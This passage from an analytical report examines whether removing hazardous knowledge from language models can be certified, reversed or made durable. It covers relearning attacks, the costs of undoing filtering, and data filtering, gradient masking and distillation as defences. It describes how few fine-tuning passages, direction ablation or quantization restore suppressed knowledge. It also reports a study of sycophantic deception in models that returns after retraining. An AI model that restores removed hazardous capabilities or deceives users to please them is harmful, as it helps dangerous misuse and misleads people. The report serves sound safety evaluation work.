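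The difficulty is in meeting the assumptions. Many certified methods work only for convex problems, in which training has a single lowest point to find, and *SoK* (2026) notes that modern neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Other methods need the error to change smoothly as the weights change, often at a known maximum rate. Koloskova and colleagues avoid both requirements. In their main method they shrink the weights to a fixed maximum size, then fine-tune on the retained data in steps of limited size and add random noise at each one. Without a further penalty on large weights, a sufficient noise variance is

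σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γK)² ÷ (ε²K),

where C₀ is the limit on the weights, C₁ the limit on each gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment that training calls for), γ the learning rate and K the number of steps. A stronger guarantee means a smaller ε and therefore more noise. The noise damages the model, so they repair it afterwards with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data.

Koloskova and colleagues tested certified unlearning on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training images. The larger network regained 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also certified a small trainable section on top of a larger, unchanged network. Llama 3 8B has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the 20,000-parameter network. They warn that very large models will be harder because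 the method adds noise to every parameter.

A buyer offered such a certificate should also ask what the comparison model is. Koloskova and colleagues' definition requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set would give a similar result. They mostly compare their output with that of the same noisy procedure applied to a model trained without the forget set, rather than with that model itself.

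### Why it covers examples and not abilities

Suppose the forget set is 500 virology papers and the guarantee holds perfectly. Textbooks, reviews and lecture notes in the retained data still cover much of the same material, so a retrained model would learn virology from them, and the unlearned model may know just as much. The agency could then hold a true certificate and still have its original problem. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a model trained without the forget set still gave many responses containing the information it was supposed to lack. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but which could still draw something close to him because it had learned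 from people's personal photographs.

Conversely, a method that removed all dangerous virology knowledge could fail the retraining certificate, because its model would have less of that knowledge than the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues point out that if the retrained model has an ability, correct unlearning should leave that ability alone. The formal guarantee is therefore a good fit for a privacy request about particular records, but a poor one for a buyer who cares what the model can help people do.

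### The impossibility argument

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a large class of unlearning methods cannot reliably match a retrained model. They define retrain equivalence as keeping the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set below a small tolerance.

1. Developers train language models in stages, and two models that see the same datasets in a different order end up with different weights.
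2. A local unlearning method computes its changes from the forget set alone.
3. The method has no access to the order of training, so it applies the same rule to both models.
4. That rule drives the two models' predictions apart.
5. Two models with very different predictions cannot both be close to the same retrained model, so the method fails for at least one of them.

Most of the work goes into showing that the predictions diverge. Yu and colleagues prove it for linear regression with more parameters than data points, using gradient ascent, which is training in reverse so that the model gets worse on the forget set. If Δθ₀ is the initial difference between the two sets of weights, then after t steps it is

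Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δθ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and the matrix M depends on the step size and the forget set. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies in directions the forget set affects, so the gap in predictions eventually grows exponentially.

Language models are not linear, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on the same four datasets, placing the forget set (polite refusals to unsafe requests) first, second, third or last, and then applied three local unlearning methods. Gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama lowered the average log probability of those refusals by 14.9 when the forget set had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. The loss of mathematical accuracy differed by over 20% between orders. In a separate experiment with six orders,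 unlearning suppressed only the exact wording it targeted in four of them, and also suppressed a paraphrase in the other two.

The retrained model would depend on the order too, so each unlearned model should arguably be compared with a model retrained in the same order. Even so, after a long run of gradient ascent the unlearned models cannot both match their retrained counterparts, because the two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep diverging. But developers usually stop after relatively few steps, before the model breaks down. For these shorter runs, the argument depends on the experiments, which show that order matters a great deal but do not measure the distance to a retrained model.

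Yu and colleagues' result does not cover methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified procedures with greater access to the data or model. CUT has a retain term, so it is not strictly local. A developer can also promise something other than retrain equivalence, as a seller of hazard removal probably should. A good result on one model does not carry over to another, even one trained on the same data, so a buyer who licenses a method needs a test of every model it treats.

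### A definition of reversal for a contract

A buyer needs a quantity that a certifier can measure again later. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate nearly meets this need, but it does not subtract the score of a never-learned model, one trained without the hazardous material. Suppose that after a relearning test the original model scores 70%, the unlearned model 58%, and the never-learned model 42%. The recovery rate is 58/70, or 83%, which suggests that the unlearning almost completely failed. But by the same formula, the never-learned model would have a recovery rate of 60%, although it had nothing to recover.

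A contract can fix this with a subtraction. Let b be the agreed budget, A_u(b) the accuracy of the unlearned model after a relearning test on that budget, and A_n(b) the accuracy of the never-learned model after the same test. The excess is

E(b) = A_u(b) − A_n(b),

and a reversal has occurred if E(b) is larger than an agreed margin. In the example the excess is 16 points. The original model's excess was 28 points, so 57% of what the seller could have removed is still within reach.

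This is the same kind of subtraction as in the carbon equation, except that the carbon baseline is what happens if the seller does nothing, while the never-learned model is what happens if the seller does the job perfectly. A carbon project never has to replace more credits than it earned. Similarly, an unlearning seller's liability should stop at the original model's excess, 28 points here, because nobody could have removed more.

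For the promise to mean much, the budget has to specify the training text, the number of steps, the range of learning rates and the number of attempts, and both models must get the same search for the best settings. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) derives a mathematical limit on how far an attack can raise a forgotten answer above its rivals. The limit holds only for a stated class of attacks and loosens as the steps become larger or more numerous. It also overestimates the effect of the attacks in the paper by a factor of 10 to 100, so for now a contract would have to rely on measured scores.

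The margin has to exceed the noise in those scores. On the 868 more robust biology questions from WMDP, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores could extend as much as 4.7 points either way if their errors are independent. A three-point margin would therefore produce false alarms. Carbon projects must report the pessimistic end of the uncertainty interval, and an unlearning contract could copy that rule, as long as the margin allows for it.

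### When there is no never-learned model

For most large models, nobody has trained a version that never learned the forget set, and nobody will because of the cost. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating clearly what it does and does not approximate. They suggest a smaller retraining study, or a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training. The saved copy works well if the hazardous material was added at a late stage, but it is little use if the biology papers were mixed into pretraining from the start, because the copy would also lack most of the model's other knowledge.

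Pairs of small models, one trained with the hazardous papers and one without, are more widely available. But a large model trained without the papers would probably learn more from the same budget than a small one. The small model's score would then be too low a baseline, and the seller would pay for knowledge that any capable model could pick up.

Independent facts avoid much of this problem. Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. After retraining on T, it scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If the test questions are independent, the parties can set the baseline in advance at the guessing rate, plus whatever a model can gain from the wording of the options alone. This should be the default for factual knowledge. For skills, the parties will have to use the small models and allow for their bias. Either way, they should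 agree on the substitute when they sign, because in a dispute each side will favour the one that suits it.

### Hard cases

Somebody could download the unlearned model and train it on papers that contain the test answers. A never-learned model would also learn from those papers, so the excess would stay small and the seller would owe nothing. This is fair because the knowledge came from the papers, although the buyer may be no safer. If the unlearned model learns the material faster than the never-learned one, the difference does count, because it comes from something left in the weights. A large enough training budget would hide that difference by bringing both models close to perfect scores, so the agreed training text should leave out the answers, as T does. A seller could also promise that reteaching the material will be slow or expensive, but that is a separate promise with its own price.

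A user can also paste a virology paper into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. Bogen and colleagues warn that this can make a model behave as if it had never unlearned the material. This is not a reversal, because the weights have not changed and a model that never learned the material could use the same paper, as models trained on filtered data do. The relearning test should therefore be closed-book, with no such material in the prompt. A buyer who wants protection against this use needs a control on what reaches the model, which the provider of a closed model can apply but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

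Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which is called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantization alone exposed information that a model had apparently forgotten. Quantization adds no new knowledge, so any hazardous knowledge that reappears was already in the model and counts as a reversal. The contract should list the common compression formats in the budget so that the seller cannot call them unforeseen.

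The certificate does not cover the compressed file. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the procedure that a proof describes from the file that a developer releases, which contains rounded numbers. Under its scheme, any repair or re-encoding that changes the file creates a new artefact that must be certified again. The seller's guarantee is separate from the certificate, so the seller can still be liable if the compressed copy fails, even though that copy has no certificate until someone tests it.

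A successor model is the hardest case because the answer depends on how the developer made it. If the developer continued training from the treated weights, the successor is a heavily fine-tuned copy, and a fair comparison would need a never-learned model with the same extra training. In practice, the parties would have to rely on independent facts and check that the new training text did not contain them. If the developer started again from unfiltered text, the successor is untreated and will have the hazardous knowledge, even though no unlearning has been reversed. A buyer who wants successors covered must therefore say so in the contract and require the developer to treat and test each one.

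Separate certificates for each version may not cover the versions taken together. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes pointwise certification, which covers a single release, from pathwise certification, which covers the whole sequence. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can keep the old versions and compare them with the new one.

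## How easily unlearned knowledge returns

Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of at least 88% came from three methods and one main model. Researchers have since tried many more methods, some built to resist relearning, and have cut the training needed to restore the knowledge to as few as five passages of text. Most of the methods still fail. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no family of methods it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. A buyer who wants hazardous knowledge removed may not need a standard that strict, so how much knowledge returns, and after how little training, matters more.

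### Training on related material

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) first appeared in October 2025 and was later revised for a 2027 conference. The revised version compares twelve unlearning methods, which it sorts into three families. One family makes the forget text less probable. Its best-known member is negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget text as an answer the model should reject. A second family, which includes RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on that text. The third trains the model to refuse or to reply "I don't know."

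They applied all twelve to the biology part of WMDP, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few hundred passages from the forget set or on several thousand examples of an unrelated task. The unrelated tasks were school arithmetic, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of training weakened the unlearning, and the related passages generally did more damage even though there were far fewer of them. They repeated the test for one method from each of the first two families on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, with these WMDP scores:

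| Method | After unlearning | After related training | After arithmetic | After film reviews | After sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 69% | 60% | 53% | 70% |
| RMU | 32% | 79% | 32% | 36% | 35% |

Some of the rise in accuracy after related training may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. WMDP's biology forget set includes the papers its questions were based on, so retraining on that set can teach a model the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by testing only on facts they had left out of the retraining.

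In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a close relative of RMU to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from Zephyr-7B. The biology score fell from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five passages from the biology forget set, too few to teach a model much biology, brought the score back to 59.0%. Five passages about cybersecurity brought it back to 58.1%. The cybersecurity passages presumably contained no virology, so almost all of that recovery must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

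*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, from July 2026, extends the finding to fourteen methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on twenty examples from the forget set, then tested it on the rest. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much wording it shared with the correct one. On the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, the fourteen methods averaged 0.41, and even the most resistant scored 0.34. The measure gives some credit for phrasing an answer in the right style, which twenty examples can teach, so 0.41 overstates how many facts came back. But the paper reports substantial recovery for every method.

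### Models hardened against relearning

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026), Tang and Khanna tested larger models, with 32 billion parameters, and removed a behaviour instead of knowledge. Their two models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1, could answer a trivia question correctly when asked neutrally, but would endorse a user's wrong answer if told to keep the user happy. The basic treatment trained each model to give the same answer under that pressure as it gave when asked neutrally. A hardened treatment also simulated a short bout of retraining towards deception at each step, then adjusted the weights so that the honest answer would survive it.

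Before treatment, QwQ endorsed the wrong answer on 71.1% of test questions and R1 on 63.1%, according to an automatic check. The table shows the same measure after treatment and after retraining on examples of the deception that the treatment had removed.

| Model and treatment | Before retraining | After 10 examples | After 25 examples | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, basic | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% | 72.5% |
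| QwQ, hardened | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% | – |
| R1, basic | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% | – |
| R1, hardened | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% | 67.0% |

A certifier who stopped at ten examples would have passed the hardened QwQ, but retraining on twenty-five would have left it worse than the untreated model. R1 only partly reverted at twenty-five examples and failed by fifty. The result at ten examples also does not cover every attack of that size. When Tang and Khanna retrained on the same ten examples more aggressively than in the attacks simulated during hardening, the rates rose to 72.9% on QwQ and 49.5% on R1.

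They also gave the ten examples to the untreated models, to see how much of the deception was newly taught. The examples made QwQ deceptive on only 44% of the questions it had previously handled honestly, and R1 on 31%. Deception therefore returned to the treated models more readily than it spread in the untreated ones, which suggests that the basic treatment had left much of it in place.

Hardening reduced the models' compliance with harmless formatting instructions. Compared with a basic treatment on the same data, it lowered QwQ's compliance from 89.4% to 70.6% and R1's from 64.2% to 45.0%. It is also unclear how far these results apply to hazardous knowledge. Treating a model for deception changes only what it does with facts it still knows, and that change may be easier to reverse than the loss of a virology protocol.

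### Why the knowledge comes back

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Across many texts, those lists vary a great deal in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in the many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and leaves the minor ones nearly as they were. Relearning then reverses the dominant changes, often by more than 90%. Their theory, which treats the model as approximately linear, puts the share of the change recovered along component k after T steps of relearning at about

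1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 3%.

The proposed remedy removes the dominant components from the unlearning calculation so that it acts on the minor ones. On its own it barely helped, lowering RMU's cybersecurity score after relearning by less than one percentage point. Most of the protection came from CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of each weight update. With an unlearning method called MLP Breaking, CIR cut the score after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding the new remedy cut it to 31.6%. General knowledge declined very little. These results support the explanation, since CIR rests on much the same idea as the new remedy.

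If unlearning shifts a model's activity in only a few directions, someone who has the original model should be able to find the shift and cancel it. Dang and colleagues did this on their unlearned Zephyr model without any fine-tuning, and the biology score rose from 26.8% to 62.8%.

Another explanation is that knowledge returns easily if unlearning ends at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights steeply raises the penalty that the method minimises and is enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for nearby weights at which the unlearning works worst and trains against those, which should make the unlearning less sensitive to small changes.

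Fan and colleagues found that NPO resisted both related and unrelated training better with this addition. They also mapped the landscape around two other hardened models. TAR's was smooth, and the model resisted well, though it lost much of its ability outside multiple-choice tests. The other model's was rugged, and it did not consistently improve on plain RMU. Two maps are limited evidence, and some of the same researchers had proposed the sharpness-aware version of NPO.

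*Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports less encouraging results for hardening. Seven hardened versions of NPO averaged 0.41 after the twenty-example test, against 0.35 for plain NPO. The comparison is a little unfair, because three of the seven, including the sharpness-aware one, had forgotten much less than plain NPO before relearning began. The other four averaged 0.35, the same as plain NPO, so hardening brought them no benefit. It remains unknown how well the sharpness-aware version would do if it first forgot as much as plain NPO.

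The same paper proposes its own explanation, based on answer margins. At the word where the model is least certain of its answer, the margin is

m = log p(correct word) − log p(most likely wrong word).

A one-billion-parameter reference model trained without the forget set had an average margin of −4.01, which makes the wrong word about 55 times as likely as the correct one. The fourteen unlearned models of the same size stopped between −2.33 and −0.14, where the wrong word is at most about ten times as likely. A little retraining can then make the correct word more likely than the wrong one again.

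On this account, the methods stop short because many of them push less against a word as its probability falls, while the retain term keeps pulling the other way. Once the two forces balance, training for longer does not help. The researchers derived this balance for NPO and its relatives but had to assume it for RMU and a few others, whose measured margins also stopped short. The farther a method stopped from the reference, the more the model tended to relearn, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on the smallest model and 0.78 on the largest.

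The proposed remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a push that does not fade until the margin reaches the reference. It cut the average score after the twenty-example test from 0.41 to 0.18 and helped in all 97 comparisons, which covered several model sizes and a second benchmark. However, the models' average score on material they should have kept fell from 0.27 to 0.11. RMU's fell to zero, which makes the model useless to a buyer, however little it relearns. The damage to broad knowledge was milder on the larger models, where MMLU scores stayed within three points for eleven of the fourteen methods. A variant that needs no reference model protected almost as well but did more damage to the knowledge that should have been kept.

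The three explanations could all be true, since a change can be confined to a few directions, sit in a narrow valley and stop short of its target at the same time. These papers do not test them against one another. For a buyer, the remedies differ most in their downsides, which look smaller in the work on minor components than in Margin Calibration, although the two studies used different facts and measures.

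### Whether unrelated training can reverse unlearning

In the cases so far, someone retrains the model on related material, usually on purpose. A buyer also needs to know whether a customer could restore the knowledge by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else.

Fan and colleagues found that training on an unrelated task can restore unlearned knowledge. When they trained a Qwen2.5-14B model unlearned with NPO to judge pairs of sentences, it recovered as much as when they trained it on the forget set. In January 2026, however, Dang and colleagues found that training on up to 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dang and colleagues tested only relatives of RMU, and unrelated training on Qwen also restored little of what RMU had removed.

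The choice of unrelated text matters too. Dang and colleagues took their Wikipedia passages from a different part of the collection that supplied their retain set. The unlearning had already trained the model to keep its behaviour on such text unchanged, so further training on similar text may have moved the weights very little. Fan and colleagues used tasks unlike the retain set, and many more examples. Fan and colleagues' favourable result for one hardened method has a similar weakness, because that method used the arithmetic problems during unlearning and arithmetic was then one of its three tests.

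NPO may also be fragile because it damages the model's general ability to answer questions. Fan and colleagues found that it pushes the scores of all four answer letters down to similar low values, and that their NPO-treated Qwen model solved none of the arithmetic problems, compared with 90% for RMU. Training on almost any task with clear answers might repair this damage and make the biology knowledge accessible again. They did not test this, but it would explain why training on judging sentence pairs, which requires choosing among fixed labels, restored so much.

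The choice of method probably does not fully determine whether unlearned knowledge returns. Dang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unrelated fine-tuning did restore knowledge, including the one whose attack methods they reused. Tang and Khanna report a more reassuring result. When they trained their treated models further on honest answers to related questions, deception rose only from 1.1% to 2.2% on QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% on R1. This was a mild test, because the training reinforced the behaviour they wanted to keep.

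Fault depends on whether unrelated fine-tuning can restore the knowledge or only training on related text can. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an NPO-treated model to sort patient letters, and this restores the model's virology knowledge. The hospital had no reason to expect this and might never find out. The seller chose the method and could have tested it against ordinary fine-tuning, so under the UN carbon rules this would probably count as an avoidable reversal, for which the seller is responsible. If only related text restores the knowledge, a contract can forbid customers to train on such text, and a customer who does so bears at least part of the blame.

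"Related" needs a careful definition, though. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, general cybersecurity text from outside the forget set helped restore biology knowledge, apparently because the same treatment had suppressed both. A security company could therefore breach the biology guarantee by training on its own manuals. A fair contract would define related material as anything covering what the seller removed in the same treatment, and would require the seller to disclose everything it removed. Ordinary fine-tuning on anything else should count as expected use, at the seller's risk.

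### Small models, proxy questions and invented authors

The knowledge experiments used models with one to 14 billion parameters, and the only 32-billion-parameter results concern deception. A much larger model might store a fact in more places, which would make it harder to remove, or might give a method more room to separate dangerous material from harmless material. The margin explanation already fits less closely at eight billion parameters than at one billion, so extrapolating from these models to much larger ones is risky.

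WMDP's multiple-choice scores don't show differences that a buyer would care about. Fan and colleagues also asked for free-text answers and measured how often these contained the correct fact. The share was 70% for the original Llama model, 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU, although the two unlearned models had similar multiple-choice scores. NPO's low figure partly reflects broken output, such as one repeated string. WMDP is also only a proxy for danger, so a rise in score from 27% to 59% doesn't measure how much danger has returned.

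Researchers must first teach the model about TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning, which raises a different difficulty. These facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays were with two of three methods. If so, the failure of fourteen methods on TOFU is a bad sign for removing real virology knowledge, and Margin Calibration's success is weaker evidence that it would work on that knowledge.

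The difference is sometimes reversed. Fan and colleagues compressed NPO-treated models to four-bit numbers. On a benchmark that installs passages from books by fine-tuning, the score for forgotten material rose from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100. On WMDP, the score stayed at 28%. A seller's results on installed facts could therefore overstate or understate how well a method works on the knowledge the buyer wants removed.

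## Methods that cost more to reverse

No unlearning method can guarantee that knowledge is removed permanently, because anyone with the weights can teach it to the model again, as with virology from biology papers. A buyer learns more by asking how much computing, data and skill someone would need to restore the knowledge, though the answer means little unless the parties also state how much of it has to return. The cost of reversal also has a ceiling. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that no attacker will spend a large part of what the original training cost, because the same money would buy a new model with no safeguards.

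Most post-training methods are easy to reverse, since a few passages of text can undo them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) attributes this to the way models are organised, which makes it hard to remove a single ability after training. Most methods that are harder to reverse either act during the original training or rebuild much of the model afterwards.

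### Filtering the training text

*Deep Ignorance* trained language models from scratch on text from which material related to biological weapons had been removed. The filter had two stages so that it could process hundreds of millions of documents with little computation. The first stage checked each document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The second stage was a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which checked whether each remaining document concerned the hazardous subjects. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

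Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific and instructional material. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword stage had flagged, about 8% of the main text and 9% of the final mix. For a weakly filtered model, they used the classifier on the final mix only, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. They saw no damage to abilities outside biology. When they scored each possible answer to a WMDP question separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

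They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model to sort letters is therefore unlikely to restore its virology knowledge by accident.

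Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence they tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it, which makes this weakness less alarming. A model that explains the paper would still give a novice some help.

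Their models were also weak by current standards. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas the four untreated open models mentioned earlier scored 78% or more. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from what the filter lets through. Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning among models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, so a buyer who wants to remove deception or rudeness would need a different method.

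### The price of undoing a filter

Running ten thousand steps is inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs less than $100. The original team's four attack runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. A single run that adjusts all the weights would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

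*Deep Ignorance* presents the attack as one that the filtered models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same attack as enough to recover the lost performance. If the models had not fully recovered that performance after 10,000 steps, $50 pays for only a partial reversal. That would not help the buyer much because, as *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges, anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at very little extra cost.

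In their own experiment, from October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues used protein language models, which learn by guessing hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, and a malicious user might use one to help design a pathogen. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones.

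Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. At the same rate, the reported figures imply about $14 for the model with 650 million parameters and about $1 for the one with 150 million. Cost rises with size, although much of the increase between the two largest models is because the bigger one needs about four times as much computing per token. If cost rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model with 300 billion would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This extrapolation from protein models to language models is crude, but it suggests that the cost would deter a casual attacker and not an organised group.

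All these figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so getting them is no obstacle, but data on weapons may be the largest expense. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggests that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

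That estimate could easily be too high. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for the work on chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology forget set consists of published papers, so an attacker would mostly be paying someone to select the right ones, which a filter already does. Anyone who runs a good filter over public web text and keeps what it rejects has a fair start on a hazardous training set. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its filtering code but withheld the text it had removed. A buyer of a filtered model would be wise to ask the seller to keep both the code and the removed text private.

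An attacker without the missing data can also recover some of the lost capability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the model's original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only 33% on a second set of viral measurements.

### Pushing knowledge away during training

Filtering leaves the removed documents unused. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of them to push the model away from the removed subject while it is still learning everything else. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text most related to it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

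They measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make a treated model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 0.15 million against filtering followed by RMU. Suppression during training raised this to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it grows with model size, at least up to a billion parameters. General ability hardly suffered, but performance in biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, fell a little more than under filtering alone. The gain was also less lasting on medical exam questions. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had no advantage over one trained on data with individual medical words removed instead of whole documents.

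A twentyfold increase is less impressive when expressed in money. Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the hourly price that Maiwald and colleagues used. Four cents is not an estimate of what a dangerous model would cost, because the model is small and matching its unfiltered counterpart is a low bar. But a seller who advertises "20 times harder to reverse" should have to state the baseline.

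### Confining knowledge to removable parts

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would let more hazardous text through for the model to learn from. The paper's alternative, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains on all the data but steers hazardous knowledge into a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes.

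It works by treating three kinds of text differently:

1. On text labelled hazardous, the program updates only the reserved parameters.
2. On text labelled safe, it switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. On unlabelled text, it trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled hazardous text adds little hazardous knowledge to the remaining parameters, because once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, even unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small bilingual model, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as ordinary training on about one million tokens would have made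 it.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to make the model match an untreated one. A strictly filtered model also took 92 million tokens, a loosely filtered one took 85 million, and one treated with RMU took only 13 million. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, the 92-million-token attack would cost about a dollar. SGTM also slowed general learning by about 5%, which may explain part of its resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a loosely filtered model of equal general ability, the two ended up relearning at about the same rate.

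*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on a subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the shared parts. The paper tests modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can serve any combination of the four from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination. Anthropic, which supplied computing for the larger experiments, argues that controlling what a model knows protects better than refusals and screening, because those leave the knowledge in place for a determined attacker.

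GRAM performed much like filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and better when labels were missing. With half the training text unlabelled, a filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. However, the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a bigger one to recover some of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model. They also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. The separation gives no protection until the developer deletes the modules, because a thief who copies the complete file gets the virology as well.

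The token counts in these studies are not comparable. Filtering resisted attack for 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test and for 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' test. The models, subjects and starting gaps differed, and Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker whichever training settings worked fastest against each model. *Deep Ignorance* reports a single learning rate for all its attack runs, so a better-tuned attack might have succeeded sooner. Buyers can fairly compare two methods only if the same tester attacked both in the same way.

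### Distillation after unlearning

None of this helps an agency whose model already exists. The most promising approach there is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a small model that knew English and Korean and trained it to imitate a model that had only ever learned English. They trained a second student, with random starting weights, to do the same. Both students behaved almost exactly like the teacher. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the second student learned it about as slowly as the teacher did, but the first relearned it quickly because its weights still held knowledge that its outputs did not show.

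It follows that a developer can leave hidden knowledge behind by moving the wanted behaviour into fresh weights. Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. The developer first unlearns the knowledge by an ordinary method, then damages a copy of the unlearned model, and finally trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damage follows

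θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

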